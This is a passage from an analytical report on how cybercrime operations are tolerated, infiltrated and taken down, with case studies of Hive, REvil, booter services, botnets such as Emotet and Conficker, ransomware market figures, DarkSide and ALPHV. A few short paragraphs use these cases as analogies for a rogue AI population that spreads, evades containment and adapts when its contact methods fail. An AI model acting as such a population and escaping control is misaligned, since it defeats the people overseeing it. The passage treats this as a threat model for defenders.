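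Defenders may also hold back to avoid harming others. Police sometimes remove malware from victims' machines without telling the owners first, and a mistake could damage those machines. Companies' lawyers worry about who would be liable. Wilde and Landi ask whether takedowns push criminals towards poorer countries with weaker defences, in which case a successful action by American police may leave people there worse off.

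Diplomatic aims can outweigh punishment, even after a conviction. In a multinational prisoner exchange in 2024, the United States released Vladislav Klyushin, whose group had made $93 million by trading shares using stolen corporate information. In February 2025 it released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Both men returned to Russia. Such exchanges bring home people imprisoned in Russia, but they also give well-connected criminals reason to think that a foreign prison sentence may be short.

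Some tolerance of crime may be sensible. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom Wilde and Landi quote, points out that nobody thinks the laws against theft have failed because banks are occasionally robbed. He argues that governments often tolerate small evasions of the law because perfect control would cost too much. This is persuasive for minor offences, but ransomware victims paid more than a billion dollars in 2023, and the FBI put that year's losses from all cybercrime at $12.5 billion. The argument also assumes that someone has compared the cost of enforcement with the harm. The British figures suggest that the tolerance is less deliberate, and that police forces designed for local crime never adapted to crime that crosses borders.

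### Seven months inside Hive

Police may also leave an operation running because they have infiltrated it. Hive, a ransomware-as-a-service group, had more than 1,500 victims from June 2021 onwards and extorted over $100 million in its first year (*Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*). In August 2021, one of its attacks left a hospital in the American Midwest unable to accept new patients during a COVID-19 surge. The hospital recovered its data only after paying a ransom.

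In late July 2022, FBI agents from Tampa, Florida, got into Hive's network. Bryan Smith, the head of the FBI section for cybercriminals, described the operation in an interview for The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023). The agents did not know whether their access would last an hour or a week, so they immediately began generating decryption keys, which unlock a victim's files. They used Hive's system much as an affiliate would. FBI offices then took the keys to victims in 48 states, and agents stationed abroad took them to victims in other countries.

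The access lasted seven months. When Hive's affiliates locked a new victim's files, the agents made another key. In a few cases they spotted an attack before the encryption began and told the victim how to remove the intruders.

By the time the FBI and its partners shut Hive down in January 2023, the FBI had given decryption keys to more than 300 victims while they were under attack. It also gave about 1,000 keys to earlier victims. A school district in Texas avoided a ransom of $5 million, a hospital in Louisiana $3 million, and a food services company $10 million. The Justice Department estimates that victims avoided about $130 million in ransoms overall. Smith calls this very conservative because it leaves out what victims would have spent on lawyers and technical help. But the figure could be too high for ransoms alone, since some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower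 price.

The infiltration also showed how few attacks police normally hear about. When the FBI compared Hive's own list of victims with the reports it had received, it found that only 20% to 25% of the victims had reported an attack. Without the list, the FBI could not have offered the others a decryption key.

But Hive's affiliates kept attacking people throughout the seven months, and the last victim in the Tampa agents' district was hit only about 15 days before the shutdown. A key reaches victims only after their systems have stopped working, and it does not undo any theft of data. If the FBI had struck in July, some of these victims might have been spared, at least until the affiliates joined another group. But an early strike might have done less damage to Hive, because the continued investigation led agents to the two servers in Los Angeles.

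During those months, Hive looked to outsiders like a known group that nobody was stopping. LockBit looked the same shortly before February 2024, although officers were already collecting data inside its systems. An outsider who sees a known operation continue cannot tell whether police are unable to act, uninterested or watching it.

### When is it worth waiting?

The FBI had withheld a key from ransomware victims a year before it entered Hive's network. In July 2021 REvil attacked the customers of Kaseya, a Florida software company, and compromised between 800 and 1,500 businesses. The FBI obtained a key that could have unlocked their systems, but held it for nearly three weeks to avoid alerting the hackers while it prepared an operation against them. The hackers disappeared and their platform went offline before the FBI could act. The leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021) asked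 the FBI to explain the delay, which may have cost the victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars.

The FBI had reasons for the delay. Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* quotes a *Washington Post* report that other agencies agreed to it and that a government assessment had found the harm less severe than people first feared. FBI director Christopher Wray told lawmakers that staff also needed time to check the key for malware. SC Magazine points out that such checks did not stop the FBI from later giving keys to Hive's victims, sometimes within hours.

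An unnamed official described weighing how much a decryption key would help current victims against how much a longer operation might disrupt the criminals (TechRadar's *FBI held onto REvil decryptor for weeks before sharing with victims*). Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra harm prevented by striking later outweighs the harm victims suffer in the meantime. Defenders also have to allow for the chance that the target disappears first. REvil disappeared before the planned operation took place, and the delay had already harmed victims.

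In the Hive case, the FBI reduced the harm from waiting by helping victims while it watched. This help was probably easier to hide than it would have been with REvil. The agents made Hive's keys one at a time, as affiliates did, whereas giving REvil's universal key to hundreds of businesses at once would have been conspicuous. Smith says the FBI considers whether releasing a key would expose its investigation and make later action impossible, so there may be other cases where it could help a victim but decides not to.

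Delaying a strike to prepare it better mostly benefits future victims, while current victims are harmed during the delay. Victims who receive no warning do not know that police could have helped them, so they cannot object. The agency that decides whether to wait also gets the credit for a spectacular takedown, so it has a reason to overvalue waiting.

The FBI now intends to wait less before acting. When it published its strategy in September 2026, Brett Leatherman, the head of its Cyber Division, said "we don't sit and wait for the best opportunity to take action". The Record's *FBI releases first public cybersecurity strategy* reports that large joint operations had happened about half a dozen times a year and that Leatherman promised more frequent operations. There was no plan yet for carrying this out.

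More frequent strikes could also destroy sources of information. In August President Trump authorised federal law enforcement agencies to work with private firms on cyberattacks against foreign criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors*. Experts have warned that uncoordinated attacks could interfere with the FBI's monitoring of its targets, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Leatherman said government departments would approve and closely supervise the private operations.

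Researchers who discovered a rogue AI population would face a similar choice. Watching it might reveal where it ran and how it paid for its servers, but the population could grow in the meantime.

### Would better detection help?

Detection helps most when it connects scattered cases or finds victims who have not come forward. It does little about a suspect in a safe haven, and it may add work for an agency that already has more cases than it can investigate.

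| Cause | What would remove it | Would better detection help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot act:** operators live in a safe haven | The host government arrests or extradites them, perhaps under foreign pressure | Hardly, since police often know their names already |
| **Cannot act:** evidence is scattered and legal requests are slow | Faster treaty procedures and joint investigation teams | Somewhat, because it shows which country to ask |
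| **Cannot act:** no single body has authority over all the parts | Wider warrants within a country, and joint operations across borders | No |
| **Choose not to act:** there are too few investigators | More staff, or a higher priority for cybercrime | Only if it picks out the most harmful operations; otherwise it adds cases |
| **Choose not to act:** losses are spread over many victims | A national body that combines reports from all police forces | Yes, if it links small losses to one operation |
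| **Choose not to act:** action may harm bystanders | More precise methods, such as cleaning an infected machine and leaving it running | Yes, if it separates criminal machines from hijacked ones |
| **Choose not to act:** diplomatic aims come first | A change in the government's priorities | Rarely, unless it reveals greater harm |
| **Choose to wait:** watching seems worth more than striking | Time limits on waiting, or a duty to warn victims | Partly; it finds victims to warn, but a better view also makes watching more valuable |

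## What do takedowns change, and for how long?

After a takedown, such as the one against Gootloader, police usually announce how many servers and domains they seized. These numbers don't show whether the public is any safer. Measuring that requires counting attacks for months before and after the takedown and estimating how many there would have been without it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for services that sell denial-of-service attacks. There, events with a measurable effect typically cut attacks by 20% to 40%, and the effect wore off within three to thirteen weeks.

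### How researchers measured attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell such attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Booters do far less damage than ransomware, but their attacks are frequent and easy to observe, which makes them well suited to statistical study.

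*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses two counts of attacks. The first comes from a network of honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful ones. In the type of attack most common among booters, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A honeypot poses as one of these servers and records the address of each victim. The second count comes from the running totals of attacks that booters publish on their websites to impress customers. Booters could inflate these totals, but the large drops in attacks came at the same times in both counts.

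Attacks are more frequent during school holidays, and they were also increasing from year to year. Just comparing the weeks before and after a takedown would confuse these patterns with the effect of police action. The team therefore fitted a regression model to weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019 to estimate the number of attacks expected given the season and the trend. The table lists the five periods when attacks fell significantly below that estimate.

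| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other events | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
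| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The two broadest actions had the longest effects. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters at once, and the closure of a HackForums section removed the main place where customers compared services. Collier and colleagues think both events made it harder to find a booter that worked. When police removed only Webstresser, the market recovered within weeks. The HackForums closure did not require a raid, since the site's owner closed the section after a telephone call with an FBI agent.

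The 40% fall in October 2018 is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret, because other disruptions happened around the same time. Several other well-publicised sentences had no detectable effect, and the researchers conclude that court cases do not consistently reduce attacks.

The team looked for unusual dips in attacks and then matched them to events in the news. About a dozen candidate events fell within the period, so a chance dip could have coincided with one of them. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers attribute the rise to revenge.

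The most persuasive result came from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning British users who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The other estimates have no such comparison group. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but attacks on Britain began to rise again within a few months of its end.

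### A larger operation with a shorter effect

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then working. Thirteen more domains were seized in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied both waves of seizures. The researchers had unusually good data on the first, because they hosted the page that the seized domains sent visitors to.

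Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a replacement domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two.

The booters that returned got 80% to 90% fewer visits at their new sites than at their old ones. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks and, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, then exceeded its previous level in some datasets. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves, and small new ones appeared. Some customers may also have switched to other ways of attacking.

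Vu and colleagues estimate the December fall at 20% to 40%. They used four datasets and, like the earlier study, modelled the expected number of attacks. The table below shows their published coefficients converted into percentages. The right-hand column covers the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

| Dataset | Fall after the December 2022 seizures | Fall around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
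| Honeypots run from Cambridge | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot, another honeypot network | 43% | None (a rise that was not significant) |
| Alerts from customers of the company NETSCOUT, same type of attack | 16% | 18% |
| Booters' own totals | 13% | 9% (not significant) |

In three of the four datasets, attacks fell by a similar amount a year earlier without any police action. The estimates are also imprecise. For the Cambridge honeypots, the true fall in December 2022 could plausibly have been from 3% to 62%. The researchers still think the seizures had an effect, because all four datasets show a significant fall in 2022 and only two do in 2021. But they treat their figures as an upper limit, since part of the fall may have been seasonal.

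The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any dataset. Perhaps the less committed operators had already left and those who stayed were prepared for another seizure. If so, repeating a takedown can bring diminishing returns. But this second wave was much smaller than the first, so it is not a fair test of whether repetition works.

Preparation had also helped at least one booter in 2018. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), an account of a separate study of the 2018 seizures, describes a booter that had registered a spare domain in advance. Three days after the seizure, the spare was among the million most visited websites. The badly configured servers that amplified the attacks probably stayed online, because police had seized only the websites that sold the attacks.

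The seizures had some effects that attack counts don't measure. Twenty-three of the December booters never returned, and a few of their operators advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance work. Users on HackForums were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Fewer people may therefore take up the trade, although nobody has measured this.

### Botnets that came back, and one that did not

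Booters depend on attracting customers, but a botnet operator also has to keep control of infected machines. Defenders can take that control away and sometimes use it to remove the malware. The results have varied widely.

GameOver Zeus stole bank logins and spread CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. Each infected machine kept a list of neighbours and exchanged commands with them, so there was no central server to seize. In June 2014 investigators and security researchers filled these lists with false entries, which led the machines to servers the defenders controlled. They also blocked the domain names that the malware would try if it lost contact with its neighbours. Internet providers and security companies then helped owners clean their computers.

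Criminals released a modified version of GameOver Zeus within weeks, but it stayed far smaller than the original. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus, and the US government later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but he remained free in Russia. Extortion continued after the takedown because another ransomware program, CryptoWall, soon replaced CryptoLocker.

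TrickBot, the malware that Conti's members had used, recovered much faster. In autumn 2020 Microsoft obtained court orders against TrickBot's command servers, and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked the botnet separately. Microsoft cut off most of the servers, but the operators set up new ones, and nobody cleaned the infected machines. TrickBot kept running until its operators shut it down in early 2022.

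TrickBot's survival also helped undo a more thorough takedown. Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers, including to ransomware crews. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and used them that April to remove the malware from victims' machines, which almost completely eliminated the botnet. Emotet restarted that November, when new copies began arriving on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

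In August 2023 the FBI took control of Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and instructed them to download a program that removed the malware. New Qakbot emails appeared that December, though only in small campaigns. American prosecutors did not charge the alleged leader, who was in Russia, until 2025.

StealC also recovered from its June 2026 takedown, and Otto reports that investigators dismantled 102 of its servers in November. Its operators sell or rent the program to customers who find the victims, so the operators can restart the business by renting new servers.

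| Operation | Control of the command system | Cleaning of machines | Arrests | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Nearly complete | Yes, with the owners' help | Alleged leader remained free | No recovery |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Partial and brief | No | Two alleged developers in 2021 | Active again within weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Nearly complete | Yes, by remote command | Leaders remained free | Back after ten months |
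| Qakbot, 2023 | Nearly complete | Yes, by remote command | None at the time | Back within four months, but small |
| StealC, 2026 | Servers seized in June | None announced | None announced | Rebuilt, then seized again by November |

Takedowns lasted longest when they took control of the command system and cleaned the infected machines. TrickBot's operators kept their infected machines and part of their command system, and they recovered within weeks. Emotet's operators lost both and took ten months to return, which spared many victims. GameOver Zeus also lost both, but it never returned in strength. Arrests don't explain the difference, because the leaders of both botnets remained free. Bogachev may have decided that rebuilding GameOver Zeus was not worth the trouble, while Emotet's operators had TrickBot to help them. Five cases are too few to be sure.

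Defenders could remove Emotet and Qakbot remotely because the malware followed instructions from whoever controlled its command system. AI agents that made their own decisions might have no such system to take over. The closest precedent is malware that spreads without instructions. Mozi, which infects home routers and similar devices, lost its controllers' support in a 2023 takedown, but a substantial part of the botnet was still active nearly two years later.

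### Conficker: contained but not removed

Conficker is a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of domain names and tried to contact some of them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of the names to reach their botnet. Defenders worked out how the list was generated, then registered or blocked the names first, and they had to keep doing so. Early versions generated 250 names a day, but a later one generated 50,000.

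The machines then reported to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run in place of the criminals' own. The worm's authors lost control of the machines and eventually abandoned the botnet. But defenders could not order the worm to delete itself, because it accepted only commands with its authors' digital signature. Someone had to clean each machine separately.

More than five million computers still carried some version of Conficker in early 2011. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million were still infected six years after defenders set up the sinkhole. The paper uses the sinkhole's records to compare how quickly countries got rid of the worm. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37% a year, and much of that decline may have come from people replacing old computers. At that rate, a million infections would take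 almost ten more years to fall to 10,000.

Several countries, including Germany (BotFrei) and Australia (iCode), had set up national centres to help people clean infected machines. The researchers expected these centres to make a difference but found no evidence that they did, according to The Register (2015). Countries' general level of technical development and their use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Unlicensed copies of Windows often didn't get security updates, which may be why they mattered.

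The sinkhole's success may have slowed the cleanup. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw a botnet without a controller as too small a threat to justify cleaning up infected machines. That was reasonable for Conficker itself, but an infected machine was also open to other malware. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that up to 10% of the computers infected with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker.

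Conficker was contained in two of the three senses given in the first section. It had stopped growing, and its authors could no longer use it to do harm. But defenders could not remove it at will, even though its authors had given up and defenders knew the addresses of the machines that contacted the sinkhole. Keeping harm low also took continued work. If defenders had stopped registering the domain names while the authors were still interested, the authors could have regained control of the botnet.

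An AI population might be harder to hold in this state. Conficker's remaining machines kept using the same method to make contact for years, but capable agents could notice that it had failed and try another.

### Where ransomware attackers go after a takedown

Most affiliates remain free after a ransomware takedown. According to Check Point (2025), this is why the total number of victims soon climbs back even though brands disappear.

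The second quarter of 2025 provides some evidence that affiliates keep working after their group closes. RansomHub, LockBit and six other well-known groups stopped posting victims, yet Check Point Research found that the monthly number of victims posted across all groups was only 6% below the previous year's average. It should have fallen sharply if the affiliates had retired. Not all of these groups closed because of police action, but their affiliates had the same choice between retiring and working elsewhere as those who lose their group to a takedown.

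The total has since risen to a record. Check Point Research counted 2,122 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, and *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports 2,830 for the third quarter.

| Quarter | Listed victims | Active groups | Share of the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
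| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 to 93 | 58% |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

Displacement cannot explain all of this increase. LockBit accounted for 20% to 30% of posts before Operation Cronos, but even if all its affiliates had moved elsewhere, the total would only have stayed the same. It almost tripled between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, so new attackers must have joined or existing ones must have become more productive. The figures don't prove that takedowns failed, because the total might have grown even faster without them. Unlike the booter studies, these counts include no estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

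The market's structure has also changed too quickly to support firm conclusions about takedowns. In May 2026, Check Point Research described an industry consolidating around a few capable groups. Two quarters later, groups outside the top ten had more than half of all victims for the first time. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter, 42 had never posted a victim before.

Some newcomers present themselves as heirs to groups that police have disrupted. *How LockBit's legacy is changing the ransomware market*, published by Black Hat Middle East and Africa, describes two ransomware services whose operators claimed experience with LockBit and Qilin. One of them, Hyflock, began recruiting affiliates in May 2026. Nobody has confirmed the claims, but even if they are false, the operators evidently expect a connection with LockBit to attract affiliates two years after police tried to discredit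 the name.

### Why leak-site counts are a poor measure of harm

These totals depend on what criminals choose to publish, and trackers disagree on how much that is. For the third quarter of 2026, the research company Comparitech counted 2,627, about 200 fewer than Check Point (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives another count of almost 3,000.

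Some of the victims listed on leak sites may never have been attacked. In January 2026 a new group called 0APT opened a leak site and immediately listed more than 200 organisations. Security Point Break (2026) discusses it as part of a new type of fraud, in which criminals build a leak site and try to extort companies by threatening only their reputation. Other listings are of real attacks that happened earlier. Pogorelec reports that a group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, and that these were apparently older, unlisted cases. They count towards the record third quarter, although the attacks apparently happened before it.

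Independent confirmation is rare. Qilin claimed 701 victims in 2025, of which Comparitech could confirm 118, or 17%. The other claims may still be true, since many companies never announce attacks. The real number of attacks could therefore be anywhere from 118 to 701, or higher if many victims paid before Qilin listed them.

A count of victims also gives the same weight to a hospital that cannot admit patients and a company that had some old files copied. The group Cl0p specialises in large-scale data theft. It buys knowledge of an unknown flaw in a widely used business program, copies data from as many of the program's users as it can, and then tries to extort them one by one. Often it never enters a victim's own network or locks any files. One such campaign added about 390 victims to the total for the first quarter of 2025. Without them, Check Point's comparison of that quarter with the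 first quarter of 2026 would have shown a rise instead of a fall.

These campaigns also seem to earn less than they used to. Coveware, which helps ransomware victims, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that almost a quarter of victims paid in Cl0p's first such campaign, in 2021. Companies then had little experience judging what thieves had taken, and many saw payment as a way to make the problem disappear. Coveware now considers such campaigns much less effective.

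Payments are a better measure of what criminals gain, although they omit the cost of stopped work and repairs. In the third quarter of 2026 the average ransom payment fell by 45%, to just over $1 million, while the median rose by 167%, to $400,000. The average probably fell because there were fewer very large payments, while the typical victim who paid was paying more. Check Point Research had already reported in May that the share of victims who pay was at a record low. The number of listed victims could therefore keep rising while ransomware groups earned less in total. A takedown that made victims less willing to pay might also raise that number, because groups mainly list those who refuse.

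### KillSec and AudiA6

Two police operations in 2026 show how hard it is to see an effect in these figures. Around the end of September, an operation led by German police took five servers and the leak site from KillSec, a ransomware group active since 2024. Officers searched eight homes in four countries and made three provisional arrests. Separately, British police arrested a Dutch man, Fouad Eltibrizi, whom American prosecutors had charged over KillSec. *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports that the police prevented the exposure of at least 110 terabytes of stolen data. This directly benefits the victims, provided nobody else has a copy.

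KillSec may be less likely to return than most groups. The security company Group-IB, which took part in the takedown, says a small core team developed the software and approved each build. Its chief executive, Dmitry Volkov, argues that criminals can replace servers in weeks but cannot replace such people. Group-IB has an interest in the takedown being seen as a success, and GameOver Zeus shows that a criminal operation can end without its leader's arrest. Still, police could reach KillSec's alleged administrator, who was in Spain, but not the alleged leaders of LockBit and Qakbot.

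No measurement of the effect has appeared in the two months since. Leak-site totals are unlikely to provide one. Group-IB found 274 victims whom KillSec had named publicly since 2024, or roughly 25 to 40 per quarter. That is about 1% of the 2,830 victims listed in the third quarter of 2026, so even if KillSec disappeared completely, the drop would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The public list also understates the group's activity, since police attribute at least 500 successful attacks to it.

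AudiA6, a money-laundering service used by at least 15 ransomware operations, could in principle have been a more valuable target. Customers sent it stolen cryptocurrency and received laundered funds in less than an hour, for a commission of up to 10%. The service moved the money through accounts its operators had opened with thousands of stolen identities. On 10 June 2026, police in Georgia arrested two alleged administrators, and investigators took down 25 domains and more than 30 servers.

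Police recovered little money in the AudiA6 takedown. Palmer's *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (2026) reports that AudiA6 is suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. Police froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency and seized another €86,000, together about 0.2% of that sum. Most of the laundered money had presumably gone back to the customers long before, but the amount recovered is also only a small fraction of what the operators could have earned in commission.

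Ransomware groups listed a record number of victims in the quarter after the AudiA6 takedown, so the takedown did not visibly reduce attacks. But a group that has trouble laundering its money can keep attacking people for some time. The first sign of trouble might be higher laundering fees or longer delays, and nobody has published figures on either.

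## What limits the damage done by operations that are tolerated?

Ransomware groups listed more victims than ever in 2026, but they collected less in 2025, the latest year with figures, than in 2021. Over the same period, the losses Americans reported from all cybercrime tripled. Both sums are large, but cybercrime, including ransomware, has not come close to threatening a whole society. Several things could be limiting the damage. Criminals may avoid targets that would provoke a strong response, and the governments that shelter them may set limits. Exposure may make victims unwilling to pay and other businesses unwilling to deal with a group. Criminals may also spend their profits on themselves instead of on further attacks. Only some of these explanations would mean that visibility itself limits harm.

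### Ransom payments levelled off while fraud grew

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates ransom payments by adding up the money that reaches addresses it has linked to ransomware groups. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, adds up the losses that victims report to it.

| Year | Ransom payments worldwide (Chainalysis) | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than $820 million | $4.2 billion |
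| 2021 | $983 million | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | $567 million | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $820 million (provisional) | $20.9 billion |

The ransom totals for 2021 and 2022 come from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and the revised total for 2023 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*. The last two totals come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The entry for 2020 is a minimum, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* puts the 2025 total somewhat below the 2020 total. The right-hand column comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

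Chainalysis tends to raise its estimates as it identifies more addresses. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Koven (2022) put payments for 2021 at $712 million, and the company's later estimate for that year is 38% higher. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, so the apparent 8% fall from 2024 may disappear. Payments also more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, so they may not stay flat for a third year.

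Banks and other financial firms report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) draws on this separate source and shows a similar peak, with ransomware payments reaching a record $1.1 billion in 2023 and falling to $734 million in 2024.

The two columns of the table cover almost entirely different crimes, because fraud made up 85% of the FBI's total losses in 2025. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes these schemes largely to the Southeast Asian gangs that run scam compounds. Ransomware accounted for only $32 million, a figure the FBI calls artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and because some victims report no amount.

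Fraud also became more expensive for each victim. IC3 received 27% more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, but the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. Many victims never complain. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans' reported and unreported losses to online scams and crimes came to $148.2 billion in 2025, or $1,009 per household, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on FBI data and depends on how much crime the federation assumes goes unreported. If it is right, the losses equaled about half a percent of the American economy, which is a heavy cost but doesn't threaten the country's survival.

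Victims can lose much more than criminals earn. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, three times the ransom payments that Chainalysis has traced worldwide for that year. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom in 2023 and still put its costs at over $100 million. Damage can therefore rise even when ransom income stays flat.

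### DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline

The ransomware service DarkSide began operating in September 2020. Its leak site made it visible, but it kept operating for eight months. In May 2021 its affiliates attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. The pipeline shut down for six days, causing fuel shortages and higher prices. Colonial paid a ransom of about $5 million on 8 May.

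Within a week DarkSide's leak site was offline. Its administrator told affiliates that the group had lost its servers and the money in its payment account. The administrator also said the affiliate programme was closing "due to the pressure from the US", according to GigaLaw's *DarkSide Hackers Behind Pipeline Ransomware Attack Says It's Shutting Down*.

Other criminals became more cautious, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. REvil, a rival service, forbade its affiliates to attack hospitals, schools and government bodies, and required them to get approval for each target. The forum XSS banned discussion of ransomware programmes because, its administrator wrote, "There's too much publicity". BitMix, a service that several groups used to launder ransoms, apparently stopped working. Reuters' *Ransomware gangs disrupted by response to Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021) adds that technology companies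 and cryptocurrency exchanges were worried about getting caught up in the American response.

This is fairly good evidence that criminals restrain themselves when they fear a strong response. Several groups changed their rules within days of the same event, and some gave publicity or American pressure as the reason. But DarkSide had been visible in April too, and it took the fuel shortage to make the groups change their rules. By then the harm had happened. Fear of a response did not prevent the attack, although it may have prevented others like it.

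Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* reports that someone emptied DarkSide's bitcoin wallet of $5 million on the day its site went down, which suggests another possible reason for the group's closure. The police may have taken the money, or DarkSide's own developers may have taken it to cheat their affiliates. The US Justice Department later announced that it had seized $2.3 million of Colonial's ransom, according to Koven (2024), but this does not establish who emptied the wallet.

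The restraint was short-lived. REvil's Kaseya attack in July 2021 hit schools and hospitals less than two months after the group had put both off limits. The same month, a new service called BlackMatter appeared, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes as a possible rebrand of DarkSide (*BlackMatter Ransomware*). BlackMatter promised not to encrypt critical infrastructure, because doing so would "attract unwanted attention to us", and claimed that a hospital hit by mistake could ask for free decryption (*Demystifying BlackMatter*, a briefing by the US health department, HHS).

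BlackMatter's affiliates soon broke the promise by attacking two American organisations in food and agriculture, a sector that the United States counts as critical infrastructure. In one case the attackers demanded $5.9 million, and the victim quoted the group's rule back to them, according to Food Engineering's *Ransomware Attacks*. The rule may still have deterred affiliates from attacking the most provocative targets, such as another pipeline, but this is hard to confirm because there is no record of attacks that never took place. By Chainalysis's count at the time, 2021 was a record year for ransom payments despite the alarm in May.

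DarkSide's closure is much weaker evidence that host states set limits. Russia may have pressured the group privately, but the best-documented intervention took place in New York, where a hosting provider shut down a server holding Colonial's stolen data after companies helping Colonial had worked with the FBI. A group that later recruited some of DarkSide's people provides better evidence of such limits.

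### ALPHV and Change Healthcare

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, drew its operators from DarkSide, BlackMatter, REvil and other groups. It attacked more than 1,000 organisations in about 18 months. Between 2022 and 2024 it took in about $395 million, the most of any ransomware brand in FinCEN's data.

On 19 December 2023 the FBI announced that it had infiltrated ALPHV, seized its website and developed a tool that could unlock the files of more than 500 victims. ALPHV briefly regained control of the site and posted a reply (reproduced in Krebs on Security, 2023). The group said it was abolishing all its rules on targets except the ban on attacking Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Affiliates could now attack hospitals and even nuclear power plants, and would keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 60% to 80%.

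Over the next two months ALPHV leaked the names of nearly 70 victims, and health care was the most common sector among them. *#StopRansomware*, an advisory CISA issued with the FBI and the health department, says this was probably a response to the administrator's post.

One of the victims was Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that processes payments between American insurers and health providers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate that the attackers got in on 12 February 2024 with stolen credentials. The portal they used required no proof of identity beyond the password. The attackers copied data for nine days and then deployed the ransomware.

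UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, as Witty confirmed in The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*, but that was a small part of the cost. The attack held up billions of dollars in payments to doctors and hospitals, and the company expected it to reduce that year's profit by up to $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024). The final count of people affected was higher than that title suggests, at about 192.7 million (Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*), or more than half the population.

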